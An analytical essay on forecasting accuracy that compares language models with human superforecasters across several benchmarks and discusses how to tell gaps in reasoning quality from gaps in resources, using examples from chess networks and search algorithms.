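| What the forecaster sees | Forecasts | Bias | Information | Noise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Nothing, but believes heads has a 60% chance | 36% | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0.1996 |
| The first toss | 0% or 50% | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.125 |
| An unrelated toss, mistaken for the first | 0% or 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
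| The first toss, and an unrelated toss mistaken for the second | 0% or 100% | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

The forecaster in the last row has as much useful information as the one who sees only the first toss, but scores worse than someone who sees nothing. When this forecaster says 100%, both tosses are heads half the time, and when the forecaster says 0%, both are heads one time in six. Relabelling the forecasts as 50% and 17% improves the score to 0.167. Relabelling can't bring it to 0.125, because that requires recognising that the second toss is irrelevant.

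For real forecasts, Satopää and colleagues don't measure these quantities directly on the probability scale, because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. Someone whose forecasts average 97% has little room to vary, so a large bias would hide noise. They imagine instead that all the past and future influences on an event add up to a number Z*, and that the event happens if Z* is above zero. Z* follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. The forecaster has a personal version of this number, Z, put together from whatever signals they noticed, relevant or not. Then

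bias μ = mean of Z − mean of Z*

information γ = covariance of Z and Z*

noise δ = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

forecast = Φ(Z / √(1 − γ))

Here Φ turns a number into a probability by giving the share of a standard bell curve that lies below it. Information, γ, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 would mean knowing everything that decides the event, including what has not happened yet. For example, if γ is 0.36 and Z is 0.4, the forecast is Φ(0.4/0.8) = Φ(0.5), or 69%.

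The last equation has no terms for bias or noise because the model assumes that forecasters don't know about their own. Forecasters who knew would correct for them, and their forecasts would then look like those of an unbiased, noise-free person with less information.

### What training, teams and selection changed

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events between 2011 and 2015 for a tournament sponsored by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The researchers arranged the yes-or-no questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the current situation. Such changes happened about 19% of the time. They looked at forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known.

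The project tried three ways of improving accuracy. It randomly assigned some volunteers to a tutorial on probability, which taught them to watch for common biases and to start from how often similar events happen. It also randomly assigned some to teams where they could question each other's forecasts. Each year, it picked the most accurate 2% of forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together.

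The table shows the actual Brier scores and the model's estimate of how much each component improved them, as a percentage of the weaker group's predicted score.

| Comparison | Brier scores | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals: untrained and trained | 0.21 and 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained people: alone and in teams | 0.19 and 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
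| Trained teams and superforecasters | 0.14 and 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 0.19 and 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

Noise reduction accounted for the largest part of the improvement every time. This is most surprising for the tutorial, which the project had designed to reduce bias but which hardly did so. People who took it were just as inclined as others to expect too much change, but their forecasts scattered less. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the tutorial taught people to use numbers more consistently, for example by making them aware that 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and 90% only 9 to 1. Teams reduced bias as well as noise, perhaps because the project had told team members to argue against each other's views.

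The superforecasters had about a quarter of the noise of untrained individuals (0.28 against 1.02) and nearly twice the information (0.60 against 0.32). Satopää and colleagues conclude that "discipline may matter more than creativity here", whereas earlier accounts had praised superforecasters for spotting subtle clues in the news. Their low noise is partly a result of how the project chose them, since people with very noisy forecasts could hardly have finished in the top 2%.

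In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, the researchers estimate, as a rule of thumb, that about half of the improvement came from less noise, a quarter from less bias and a quarter from more information. In the paper, similar fractions describe the improvement that would still be possible if forecasters became perfect. From the figures in the table, the actual improvement from untrained individuals to superforecasters works out at 50% noise, 32% bias and 17% information.

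These shares depend partly on a convention, because how much information helps depends on how noisy the forecasts are. Imagine a person with no information whose forecasts jump at random between 0% and 100% on questions where yes and no are equally likely. Their Brier score is 0.5. If they get perfect information first, the score stays the same because the noise is so extreme, and removing the noise then improves it by the full 0.5. If the noise is removed first, that improves the score by 0.25, and the information improves it by another 0.25. The researchers average over all possible orders, which here attributes 0.375 to noise and 0.125 to information. This is a fair way to share the credit, but better information would help a forecaster who already has little noise by more than this average.

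The model could also misclassify its own poor fit as noise. To check, the researchers asked people to predict how computer players would behave in a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. Some people saw twice as many earlier rounds, some saw rounds with random errors, and some saw rounds in which cooperation sometimes appeared as betrayal but never the reverse. The model correctly classified the first change as information, the second as noise and the third as bias.

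### Which gains need no new evidence

In the coin example, the forecaster who mistakes an unrelated toss for the second one can halve their Brier score, from 0.25 to 0.125, by ignoring the unrelated toss. Noise is therefore the clearest case of people being less accurate than their evidence allows.

Averaging shows the same thing on real questions. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, the same four researchers replaced forecasts that untrained individuals had made alone with the crowd's average. Less noise improved the expected Brier score by 0.07. The average was also too close to 50% and lost some information, which together worsened the score by 0.02, so the net improvement was 0.05. Pooled knowledge can't explain the gain from simple averaging, because the information component fell. More elaborate methods, including prediction markets, did combine what different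 people knew.

Whether forecasters can correct a bias by reasoning alone depends on what they already know. These forecasters expected change too often. Someone who knows how rarely governments fall or treaties collapse within a few months can correct this by thinking, but someone who doesn't needs more evidence.

The information component is harder still to interpret. If two people both put the chance of two heads at 25%, one may lack evidence because they haven't seen the first toss, while the other may have seen it but reasoned badly and failed to realise that it mattered. The model assigns both of them zero information because it uses only their forecasts and the outcomes. Superforecasters may have scored higher on this component because they read more news, or because they understood the same news better. The tournament didn't give everyone the same information, so its data can't distinguish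 between these explanations.

If we count only noise, untrained individuals could in principle have gained half of the superforecasters' advantage without new evidence. That share could be as high as 100% if we also count all the bias and if information turns out to be entirely a matter of interpretation. Both figures compare groups of people. The superforecasters' information score of 0.60 doesn't mean that a better mind could obtain the other 0.40, because some of what decides an event happens after people forecast it.

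### A language model with the file held fixed

In August 2026, two of the BIN model's inventors and three researchers at the company Lightning Rod Labs applied it to a language model. This was the study in which Turtel and colleagues trained copies of one model under different proper scoring rules. The study bears on the problem of interpretation because every copy received the same question with the same summaries of earlier news and could not search for more.

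Compared with the untrained model, the copy trained on the Brier score gained 5.8% from less bias, 3.7% from more information and 0.4% from less noise. The copy trained on the logarithmic score gained 6.1% from less bias, 1.3% from more information and 2.6% from less noise. The two copies were almost equally accurate overall. When the researchers repeated the training from three starting points, the copies trained on the Brier score again had more information, and those trained on the logarithmic score had less noise and less bias.

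For all five rules in the study, the biggest estimated gain came from less bias, whereas for the human volunteers it came from less noise. The untrained model had often given high probabilities to events that didn't happen, and the trained copies gave low probabilities more often. Relabelling could have achieved much of that. The gains in information are more interesting because, with the news summaries held fixed, they must come from using the summaries better or from background knowledge picked up in training, which included the outcomes of thousands of other questions.

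Some of the untrained model's error was noise that could be removed without training. Turtel and colleagues asked it each question five times, with the same evidence, and got different answers. Taking the median of the five answers improved the average Brier score from 0.186 for a single answer to 0.179. For the copy trained on the Brier score, taking the median improved the score from 0.165 to 0.161.

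## Comparing AI with people

Turtel and colleagues gave every copy of their model the same news summaries, but no people made forecasts from them. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) gave people and language models the same file and asked both to predict which projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays in advance for products that someone hopes to make.

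### Thirty crowdfunding projects

The researchers chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money and had launched after the training cut-off of every model in the study. GPT-5 turned each project's web page into a summary of about 500 words on the product, the team and the risks, leaving out the project's name and the amount raised so far. The people and models made their predictions within three days in the autumn of 2025, and the researchers posted them online before anyone knew the results, so the answers could not have been remembered or looked up.

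Each of 19 models made 870 comparisons, judging every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order. A project's place in a model's ranking depended on how many of its 58 comparisons it won. The researchers also recruited managers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. After the researchers excluded people who seemed to have used AI or who failed attention checks, 346 managers remained. Each made only three of the same comparisons, so the managers' ranking pools the whole group's answers. Three investors, all current or recent MBA students, each ranked the 30 projects from printed summaries, on camera and without any software.

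The main measure was the rank correlation between the predicted order and the real one:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared errors in place) / (n³ − n)

Here *n* is the number of projects. A perfect order scores 1, and a random order scores 0 on average. With 30 projects, a rank correlation of 0.74 means the typical project was about six places from its correct place.

| Ranking | Rank correlation | Typical error, in places | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
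|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 6 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 9 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, pooled | 0.19 | 11 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 12 | 52% | under 50% |
| Random order | 0 | 12 | 50% | 19% |

The p-value for the gap between Gemini and the managers is 0.001. A p-value is roughly the probability of a gap at least this large if the two were equally good. The p-value for the gap between Gemini and the best investor is 0.063, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

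Gemini was also the best of 19 models, identified only after the results were in, while the best investor was the best of only three, so the comparison favours Gemini. But the average rank correlation of all 19 models, including some small ones, was 0.51, still higher than the best investor's. The researchers later repeated the test on 26 other projects, without any people. The models were somewhat less accurate, but those that had done well before tended to do well again.

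In the table's last column, the managers did about as well as the leading models. This column shows how much money a ranking's top five projects raised, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised. The published figures imply that those five took in about 88% of all the money, and that the largest accounted for about two fifths of the five's total. Anyone who left that project out of their top five could score at most 59%. The column therefore depends heavily on one or two projects and is a poor guide to skill. Still, the projects the managers ranked highest did raise nearly all the money. Most of the managers' mistakes were in ordering projects that raised little. A rank correlation counts these mistakes as much as any others, but they would hardly matter to an investor.

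Averaging Gemini's ranking with the best investor's lowered the rank correlation from 0.74 to 0.67. For two rankings with correlations r₁ and r₂ with the outcome and r₁₂ with each other, the average has a correlation of roughly

(r₁ + r₂) / √(2 + 2r₁₂)

This gives 0.67 if r₁₂ is about 0.58. In that case, the best weighting of the two rankings would give the investor's almost no weight. In this small sample, the investor seems to have noticed hardly anything useful that Gemini's ranking didn't already reflect.

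### Same summaries, different backgrounds

Gemini's lead could come from background knowledge, since it didn't have a better file than the people did. Its training data may well have included thousands of earlier crowdfunding campaigns and how much they raised. The managers had experience judging business proposals, and the investors had worked in fields such as banking and consulting, but people learn little from that work about which gadgets hobbyists will pay for in advance.

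Csaszar and colleagues think reasoning mattered more than knowledge. They compared the models' rank correlations with the models' scores on other tests. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard specialist questions, accounted for 32% of the variation in those correlations, compared with only 4% for MMLU-Pro, a test of broad academic knowledge. This is weak evidence, since many of the 19 models are variants of one another and Humanity's Last Exam also requires a great deal of knowledge. The comparison also covers only differences between models, and the difference between models and people may have other causes.

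The models and the investors also did slightly different tasks. Each project's place in Gemini's ranking combined 58 separate judgements, which cancels much of the noise, whereas each investor ranked the projects only once. The managers' ranking also pooled judgements, but each manager saw only six projects and had little chance to learn what a typical one looked like. The test would be fairer if the investors made pairwise comparisons or the models produced a single ranking.

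Rankings also don't measure calibration. Gemini put 79% of the pairs in the right order, but we don't know whether it would have been 60% or 99% sure of each choice. The 30 projects are also a narrow sample of what people try to predict, because they all come from one website and their results arrive within weeks and depend on the taste of ordinary buyers.

The study shows that a reader with the right background knowledge could have produced a much better ranking from the summaries than these particular people did.

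### When each side finds its own evidence

The largest contests between people and AI are about world events, and each side does its own research. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes how the forecasting site Metaculus compares "Pros", people it selects for their excellent records, with "bots", programs that research questions and submit forecasts automatically. In the spring of 2026, ten Pros answered 99 questions, such as what petrol would cost in the United States in April. Metaculus compared them with the ten bots that had done best on 198 other questions, so a bot couldn't get onto the team by being lucky on the 99. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

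The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts, and answered during the last hour and a half. For yes-or-no questions the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

so zero means a tie and a negative score means that the Pros did better. The last column of the table translates each average score into an example in which the Pros gave 70% to what happened.

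| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability if the Pros said 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

Metaculus reports a p-value of 0.00001 for the Pros' lead in the second quarter of 2025, so that lead was far too large to attribute to luck. For the summer of 2026, Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935. Together with the gap of 0.26 points, this implies that the results are consistent with anything from a lead of about 6.5 points for the Pros to one of about 6 points for the bots. The comparison could therefore have missed a real difference of several points, so the near tie doesn't settle whether Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is right.

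Individual Pros still did very well. Four of the ten finished the summer ahead of every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. But with more than 270 bots in the tournament, luck has a large effect on who comes near the top. Adding more bots to the team didn't help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08 against the Pros, because most bots were much worse than the best ten.

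The Pros and the bots hadn't read the same things, so an equal score doesn't mean that they reason equally well. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, which makes one of the bots, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's program read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. But such programs can't open some web pages that any person can read. A bot that matches the Pros' score may therefore be the worse reasoner if it read ten times as much, or the better one if it missed an important page.

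One part of FutureEval does keep most things equal, though it only compares bots with each other. Metaculus ran 65 bots of its own with the same instructions and different language models. Eight of the models ran in both a standard version and one that reasoned for longer. The longer-reasoning version did better in all eight pairs. That would happen by luck one time in 256 if each pair were an independent coin toss, but the pairs weren't fully independent, because all the bots answered the same questions. With the same news service, GPT-5.1's average score against the other bots rose from 4.6 to 11.3 when it reasoned for longer. So the standard versions had not drawn everything they could from the news they had.

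### The Metaculus Cup

Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, which ranks people and bots together. Astral Codex Ten reports that people came first and second in the spring 2026 Cup, which had about fifty questions, and that Preseen's AI came third. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still in progress, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of the best human with 621, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that AI is as good as the best people.

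Rankings in an open tournament can mislead in other ways. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. But most entrants answered only some of the questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of them, the bot also came 33rd, in the lower half. Metaculus (2026) says that bots can't win the Cup's prizes. People therefore have a financial reason to exaggerate their confidence in the hope of a top place, though a winning bot's makers would gain some publicity.

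### ForecastBench and its human baseline

ForecastBench is the benchmark with the best-known human forecasters. It asks yes-or-no questions, which are either "dataset questions" generated automatically from records such as share prices and conflict statistics, or "market questions" taken from public forecasting sites. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, made by the company Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

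With p-values this high, the scores are consistent with equal accuracy, but there may be too few scores to show a difference. The institute says the results are more consistent with equal accuracy than with AI being ahead. Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human forecasts in the comparison date from July 2024. Its article *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although randomised trials in the Good Judgment Project found that teams do better. Its earlier article, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, says that the superforecasters had to answer many questions in little time. On average, about eight superforecasters answered each question, whereas the company's clients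 typically get at least 16.

Because the newer AI systems answered different questions, ForecastBench has to correct for difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score

A negative adjusted score means that the forecaster beat the market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a detailed analysis by a pseudonymous writer, reports adjusted scores of −0.0173 for the superforecasters and −0.0220 for Cassi, on later questions. The superforecasters' figure comes from the 57 market questions that have been settled since they answered them, on which they scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003.

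This correction is fair only if markets were as hard to beat in 2026 as in 2024. If traders have improved since 2024, perhaps by using AI, the same adjusted score now takes more skill, and the comparison is unfair to the newer systems. It is unfair to the superforecasters if markets have become less accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute announced a new round of superforecasts for the autumn of 2026, which would remove this uncertainty.

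The published scores are also hard to compare across dates. On ForecastBench's index, which runs from 0 to 100, the superforecasters' score for market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and adjusted score hadn't changed. The score fell because the newer questions in the pool were harder for the markets.

FutureEval answers part of Good Judgment's objection. Its Pros make new forecasts every season and can talk to each other, and they too now have no clear lead over the bots. In July, before Wilson's spring and summer results came out, Good Judgment cited FutureEval in support of human forecasters, since the Pros had won by a large margin in every earlier comparison it knew of.

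A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint, that comparing one model with the median of several superforecasters is unfair to the model. The complaint is reasonable for single models, but Cassi's system also combines forecasts from several models, so comparing it with the superforecaster median is closer to comparing two small crowds.

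Good Judgment's other main objection is that the questions suit machines. Dataset questions make up half of the overall score, and answering them often depends on looking up a long series of numbers. The companies that build AI forecasters now know which records the questions come from and can prepare for them, which the superforecasters couldn't do in 2024. Some market questions are similar, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. The company says its clients ask about new situations with little data. Neither ForecastBench nor FutureEval has many questions like that, so a tie on them is weak evidence about such cases. De Neufville used to think that judgement gave people an advantage there, but he now suspects that people often use judgement because a proper analysis would take them too long.

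### Market prices as shared evidence

ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for each market question. Good Judgment objects that a system can get a decent score by copying that price. The benchmark's managers found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen, and exactly matched the price on 26 of 122 questions. The superforecasters saw prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

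Market prices help in judging how well someone uses evidence. Anyone who sees a price can match the market's score by repeating it, so a forecaster who sees the prices and still does worse over many questions has wasted information they were given.

Dominus calculates that 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard scored no better than they would have by copying the prices they saw. ForecastBench also ran its own models on the same questions with and without the price. Converted to Brier scores, where lower is better, the typical results were about 0.24 without the price and 0.10 with it. Copying the price would have scored about 0.085. So the price helped these models greatly, but they lost some of the benefit by adjusting it.

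Dominus also tested 527 forecasters against a harder standard, the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price they had seen. 442 forecasters did significantly worse than the market. Only the superforecasters and Cassi's system did significantly better, and neither result remains significant after correcting for the number of tests. About 90 of the forecasters could plausibly have been equal to the market. If all 90 were, we would expect about two to look significantly better by luck, which matches the number that did.

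Dominus argues that the correction is too strict for these two, because others had singled them out before the analysis. Taken separately, their p-values are 0.017 for the superforecasters and 0.004 for Cassi's system. The argument works for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the start. But the Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi's system in July because it had scored so well on mostly the same questions, so the argument is weaker in its case.

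Even if both beat the price, they may have done so by finding extra evidence. The *Financial Times* compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the AI was about as accurate as the market and, by its own explanations, relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters were 100% sure of a cut, while market prices implied a probability in the low nineties. The Fed did cut rates, but this proves very little, because if the true probability was 93%, a forecast of 100% would still look better than the market's 93 times out of 100.

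Combining an AI's forecasts with market prices is a better way to find out whether the AI adds any information to them. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) did this in *AIA Forecaster*, using a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. The system matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench. On 1,610 harder questions from busy prediction markets, it was slightly less accurate than the market, but its forecasts combined with the market's were more accurate than the market's alone.

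A less accurate forecaster can improve a better one if their errors differ enough. If you average two forecasts, the Brier score of the average is

(A + M + 2C) / 4

where A and M are the Brier scores of the AI and the market, and C is the average product of their errors. Suppose the AI scores 0.17, the market scores 0.16, and C is 0.15. The average then scores 0.1575, better than either. So the AI must have known or understood something that the price didn't reflect. Since it ran its own searches, we can't tell whether it had found news that traders had missed or had made better use of news they had also seen.

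Some of this system's accuracy comes from relabelling its forecasts. Alur and colleagues found that language models stay too close to 50%, so the system's final step moves the forecasts further from 50% by multiplying their log odds. For example, doubling the log odds squares the odds, so a forecast of 60%, or 3 to 2, becomes 9 to 4, or 69%. The Pros' forecasts in FutureEval aren't adjusted this way, so a comparison of reasoning should relabel both sides' forecasts or neither's.

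### A test that would hold the evidence fixed

None of these contests gives AI and good human forecasters the same file and asks them both about world events. Prophet Arena, another benchmark, partly does this by fixing which news sources the models may use. Alur and colleagues point out that this makes forecasting much easier, because searching well is a large part of the work. It also helps researchers measure reasoning separately from searching, and people could answer from the same sources.

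Suppose the organisers collect several hundred questions about future events, each with a file of original documents but no market prices. They name one AI system and one group of people in advance, so nobody can choose the winners afterwards. Each forecaster gives one probability after reading only the question and another after reading the file.

The first forecast reflects the forecaster's prior and background knowledge. The change from the first forecast to the final one shows how strongly they think the file favours one answer. For example, a superforecaster might move from 20% to 50% while the AI moves from 40% to 73%. Both have multiplied their odds by about four, so they agree on how strong the evidence in the file is, and their final forecasts differ only because their first ones did. Over many questions, the organisers could see whose changes improved their scores more.

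Background knowledge also affects how people read a file. To allow for this, the forecasters could list the outside facts they relied on. The organisers would check these facts, give everyone the combined list without anyone's forecasts, and ask for a third forecast. If the AI's lead disappeared, it probably came from knowing more facts. If the lead remained, better reasoning would be a more likely explanation, but not a certain one, because neither people nor language models can reliably list everything that influenced them.

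The organisers would also have to compare one AI forecaster with one person, or the median forecast of ten AI forecasters with that of ten people, both before and after relabelling the forecasts.

The test would need far more than 30 questions. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference *d* in average Brier score at the usual threshold, the number required is about

(2.8 × s / d)²

where *s* is how much the difference typically varies from one question to the next. If two forecasters are both near 50% and usually 15 percentage points apart, *s* is about 0.15. Detecting a difference of 0.02, which is what forecaster D gained by noticing the wind, would then take about 440 questions. With 30 questions, the difference would have to be nearly 0.08.

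## Telling a gap in quality from a gap in resources

Even if an AI kept its lead in a test like that, the lead might come only from doing more work than the people did. GPT-5.1's score more than doubled when it reasoned for longer about the same news. We have to compare two reasoners at several levels of effort to find out whether one thinks better or just thinks more.

### Accuracy curves

Suppose Kim makes several hundred forecasts from fixed files. Her Brier score averages 0.22 when she spends an hour on each question and 0.18 when she spends four hours. Plotting her score against her time gives a curve. Lou gets the same files and scores 0.18.

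If Lou took four hours a question and Kim took one, the difference between them is a resource gap. Kim would have matched Lou by working as long as he did, so their scores are two points on one curve of score against time. If Lou also took one hour, he is on a different curve and there is a quality gap. We can describe that gap as 0.04 in score for the same time, or as a factor of four in time for the same score. These descriptions can give very different impressions, because where a curve is nearly flat, a tiny improvement in score may require a huge increase in time.

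The result also depends on how we measure effort. If two computers run the same program and one is twice as fast, the faster one has a better curve when we plot accuracy against seconds, but the curves are identical when we plot accuracy against the number of operations. Operations are the better measure of computing power, but nobody can count a person's with any confidence, because estimates of how much computing a brain does differ by many orders of magnitude. Comparisons of people with machines therefore tend to use hours or money, and a quality gap on one of these scales may be a resource gap on another.

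Curves can also cross. Looking for squares was the quicker way to factor 8051 but a much slower way to factor 8049. And a curve usually leaves out work done in advance. A doctor who needs one minute per patient may have trained for ten years to be that fast. A patient choosing a doctor can ignore those years, but they matter if we want to know whether someone else could have gained the same advantage with the same work.

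### Speed, numbers and quality

In a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways in which a mind could surpass ours. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, compares these to three ways one baker can be better than another, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

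Speed and number of people are both resources, but they have different effects. The guide points out that a person who worked ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. One of its readers says that important advances per scientist fell by a factor of a thousand or more between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists grew by about the same factor. If so, adding scientists barely increased the rate of important advances. Another reader, who works on graphene, replies that the easy discoveries come first, and that his own experiments got much harder within a few years although he had not become a worse scientist.

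Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* gives the most useful account of quality for this question. It treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from as few observations as possible, which actions will work. Bostrom's examples of differences in quality include animals that never reach human abilities, however intensively people train them. On Sotala's reading, the animals had the chance to observe but could not use what they saw. This is a quality gap in the sense used here because the animals and humans had roughly the same evidence.

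Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, say the notable limit on human thinking is speed. They say this is why machines win so easily at chess, and that most work does not require fast calculation. When work does require it, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow tool for the fast part and stay in charge of the rest.

They also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. This is nearly true by definition, since anyone who copies a chess program's moves will play as well as the program. They accept that a person paired with such a program can hardly do better than defer to it. They are concerned with who will have power over the world, so it makes sense for them to consider people together with their tools. But considering them together doesn't show whether the machine reasons better than the person would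 alone.

### What universality leaves open

Deutsch argues in his interview with Patel that the brain is a universal computer. With enough time and memory, it can run any program that any other computer can, so its hardware can be inferior only in speed and memory. If somebody builds a machine that thinks faster, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

Deutsch also applies this to special parts of the brain. Suppose another mind had an organ for mathematical insight that we lack. The organ would exchange signals with the rest of that brain, so a device that computed the same signals could do the same job for us. Any remaining difference is software, which people can learn. He says that a friend of his will never speak Mandarin, but only because the friend doesn't want to enough to go through learning it.

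Patel doubts that anyone could expand a brain so easily. But even if Deutsch is right about this, universality concerns what a mind can reach eventually, and two minds that eventually reach the same conclusions can be far apart at every point before then. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a chess network that does about 7.6 billion operations to choose a move. A person with a pencil could do the same arithmetic and would play the same moves, but at one operation a second, each move would take about 240 years.

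Better methods can save even more than that. Suppose you have to divide 100 guests between two rooms so that nobody shares a room with someone they have quarrelled with. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible divisions, or about 10³⁰, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

Alternatively, you could put one guest in the left room and everyone that guest has quarrelled with in the right room. Then you would put everyone the guests in the right room have quarrelled with in the left room, and so on. If this stops before everyone is placed, you would start again with one of the remaining guests. If two guests who have quarrelled end up in the same room, no division works. Even if you reread the whole list of quarrels after placing each guest, this takes fewer than n³ steps for n guests, or fewer than a million for 100 guests. The same computer would finish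 in about a millisecond.

Faster hardware can't close a gap like this. On a computer a million times faster, trying every division would still take 40 million years. In any fixed time, the extra speed would let that method handle only about 20 more guests, whereas a method that takes n³ steps for n guests could handle a hundred times as many as before.

There is a general way to match any method without knowing it, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin described in 1973. It works for problems with answers that are easy to check. Run every possible program side by side, give each program of *l* bits about 2⁻ˡ of the time, and check the answers as they appear. If some program of *l* bits solves the problem in *t* steps, then, apart from the checking,

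time for Levin's search ≈ 2ˡ × t

The factor 2ˡ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so in the long run the running time of Levin's search grows no faster than that of the best method anyone could have. This seems to support Deutsch, because a patient person could follow the procedure and match any mind up to a constant factor. But if the method takes 200 bits to write down, about as much as 25 characters of text, the constant is about 10⁶⁰. In principle, the searcher then needs only more resources to match someone who already has the method, but the universe doesn't contain enough of them.

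Deutsch's best reply is that people can learn a method someone else has found instead of searching for it themselves. You can learn the trick for separating the guests in a minute, and from then on you are on the better curve. Human history supports him. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because of what they have learned and built. Sotala writes that novices have to reason through a situation step by step, while training lets experts see at once what to do.

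The reply has limits. Sotala cites a review that found chess masters and weather forecasters become good at their work while stockbrokers and intelligence analysts mostly don't, and he attributes the difference to the quality of their feedback. A person also has to be able to carry out the method. The network that takes 7.6 billion operations to choose a move has 191 million adjustable numbers, and reading them aloud at one a second would take six years.

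Deutsch himself thinks that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind, though installing one would take intricate changes to its neurons. If so, the difference between apes and people is largely software, yet teaching has not removed it. A weaker mind therefore may not be able to learn to close a gap even when the gap is in software. We would have to test case by case how much people can learn from a better reasoner.

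### Chess with and without search

Chess suits such tests because both players see everything on the board. Ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64% and a 400-point lead means about 91%.

Most chess programs gain strength by searching through possible continuations before they move. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports how one network's rating rises with the amount of search. The rating is 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches a move, which take less than five seconds on a single graphics card. This is purely a resource gap, since only the amount of search changed. The gains shrink towards the end, with the last tenfold increase in searches adding only 137 points.

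In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built a chess network that plays without search. It estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. It earned a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which might suggest that a better method had replaced search.

But the network had learned from 15 billion estimates by Stockfish, a leading chess program that does search, and these took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor to produce. Much of the calculation was therefore done during training rather than during the game. The researchers also used Stockfish to choose between moves when the network had practically won, because the network sometimes moved aimlessly and failed to win.

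It also isn't clear how good the network is. Its rating was 2895 in fast games against people, but 2299 in a tournament against other programs. People have only minutes for all their moves in fast games, so the 2895 compares the network with people playing well below their best. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid calling such networks grandmasters, partly because nobody has tested them at the slow time limits of serious tournaments.

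Comparing networks with each other is easier, because we can count their operations. Monroe and colleagues played Ruoss's networks against their own, Leela-CF. None of the players in this table used search.

| Network | Billions of operations per move | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss, small | 14 | 2044 |
| Ruoss, medium | 215 | 2257 |
| Ruoss, large | 427 | 2299 |
| Leela-CF, judging the position once | 7.6 | 2374 |
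| Leela-CF, judging every legal move | 152 | 2466 |

The Ruoss networks lie on one curve and Leela-CF lies on a higher one. Leela-CF was at least as strong as the largest Ruoss network while using about 1/56 of the computation. This is a gap in quality during play, but the two families were trained differently, so the table doesn't show what caused it.

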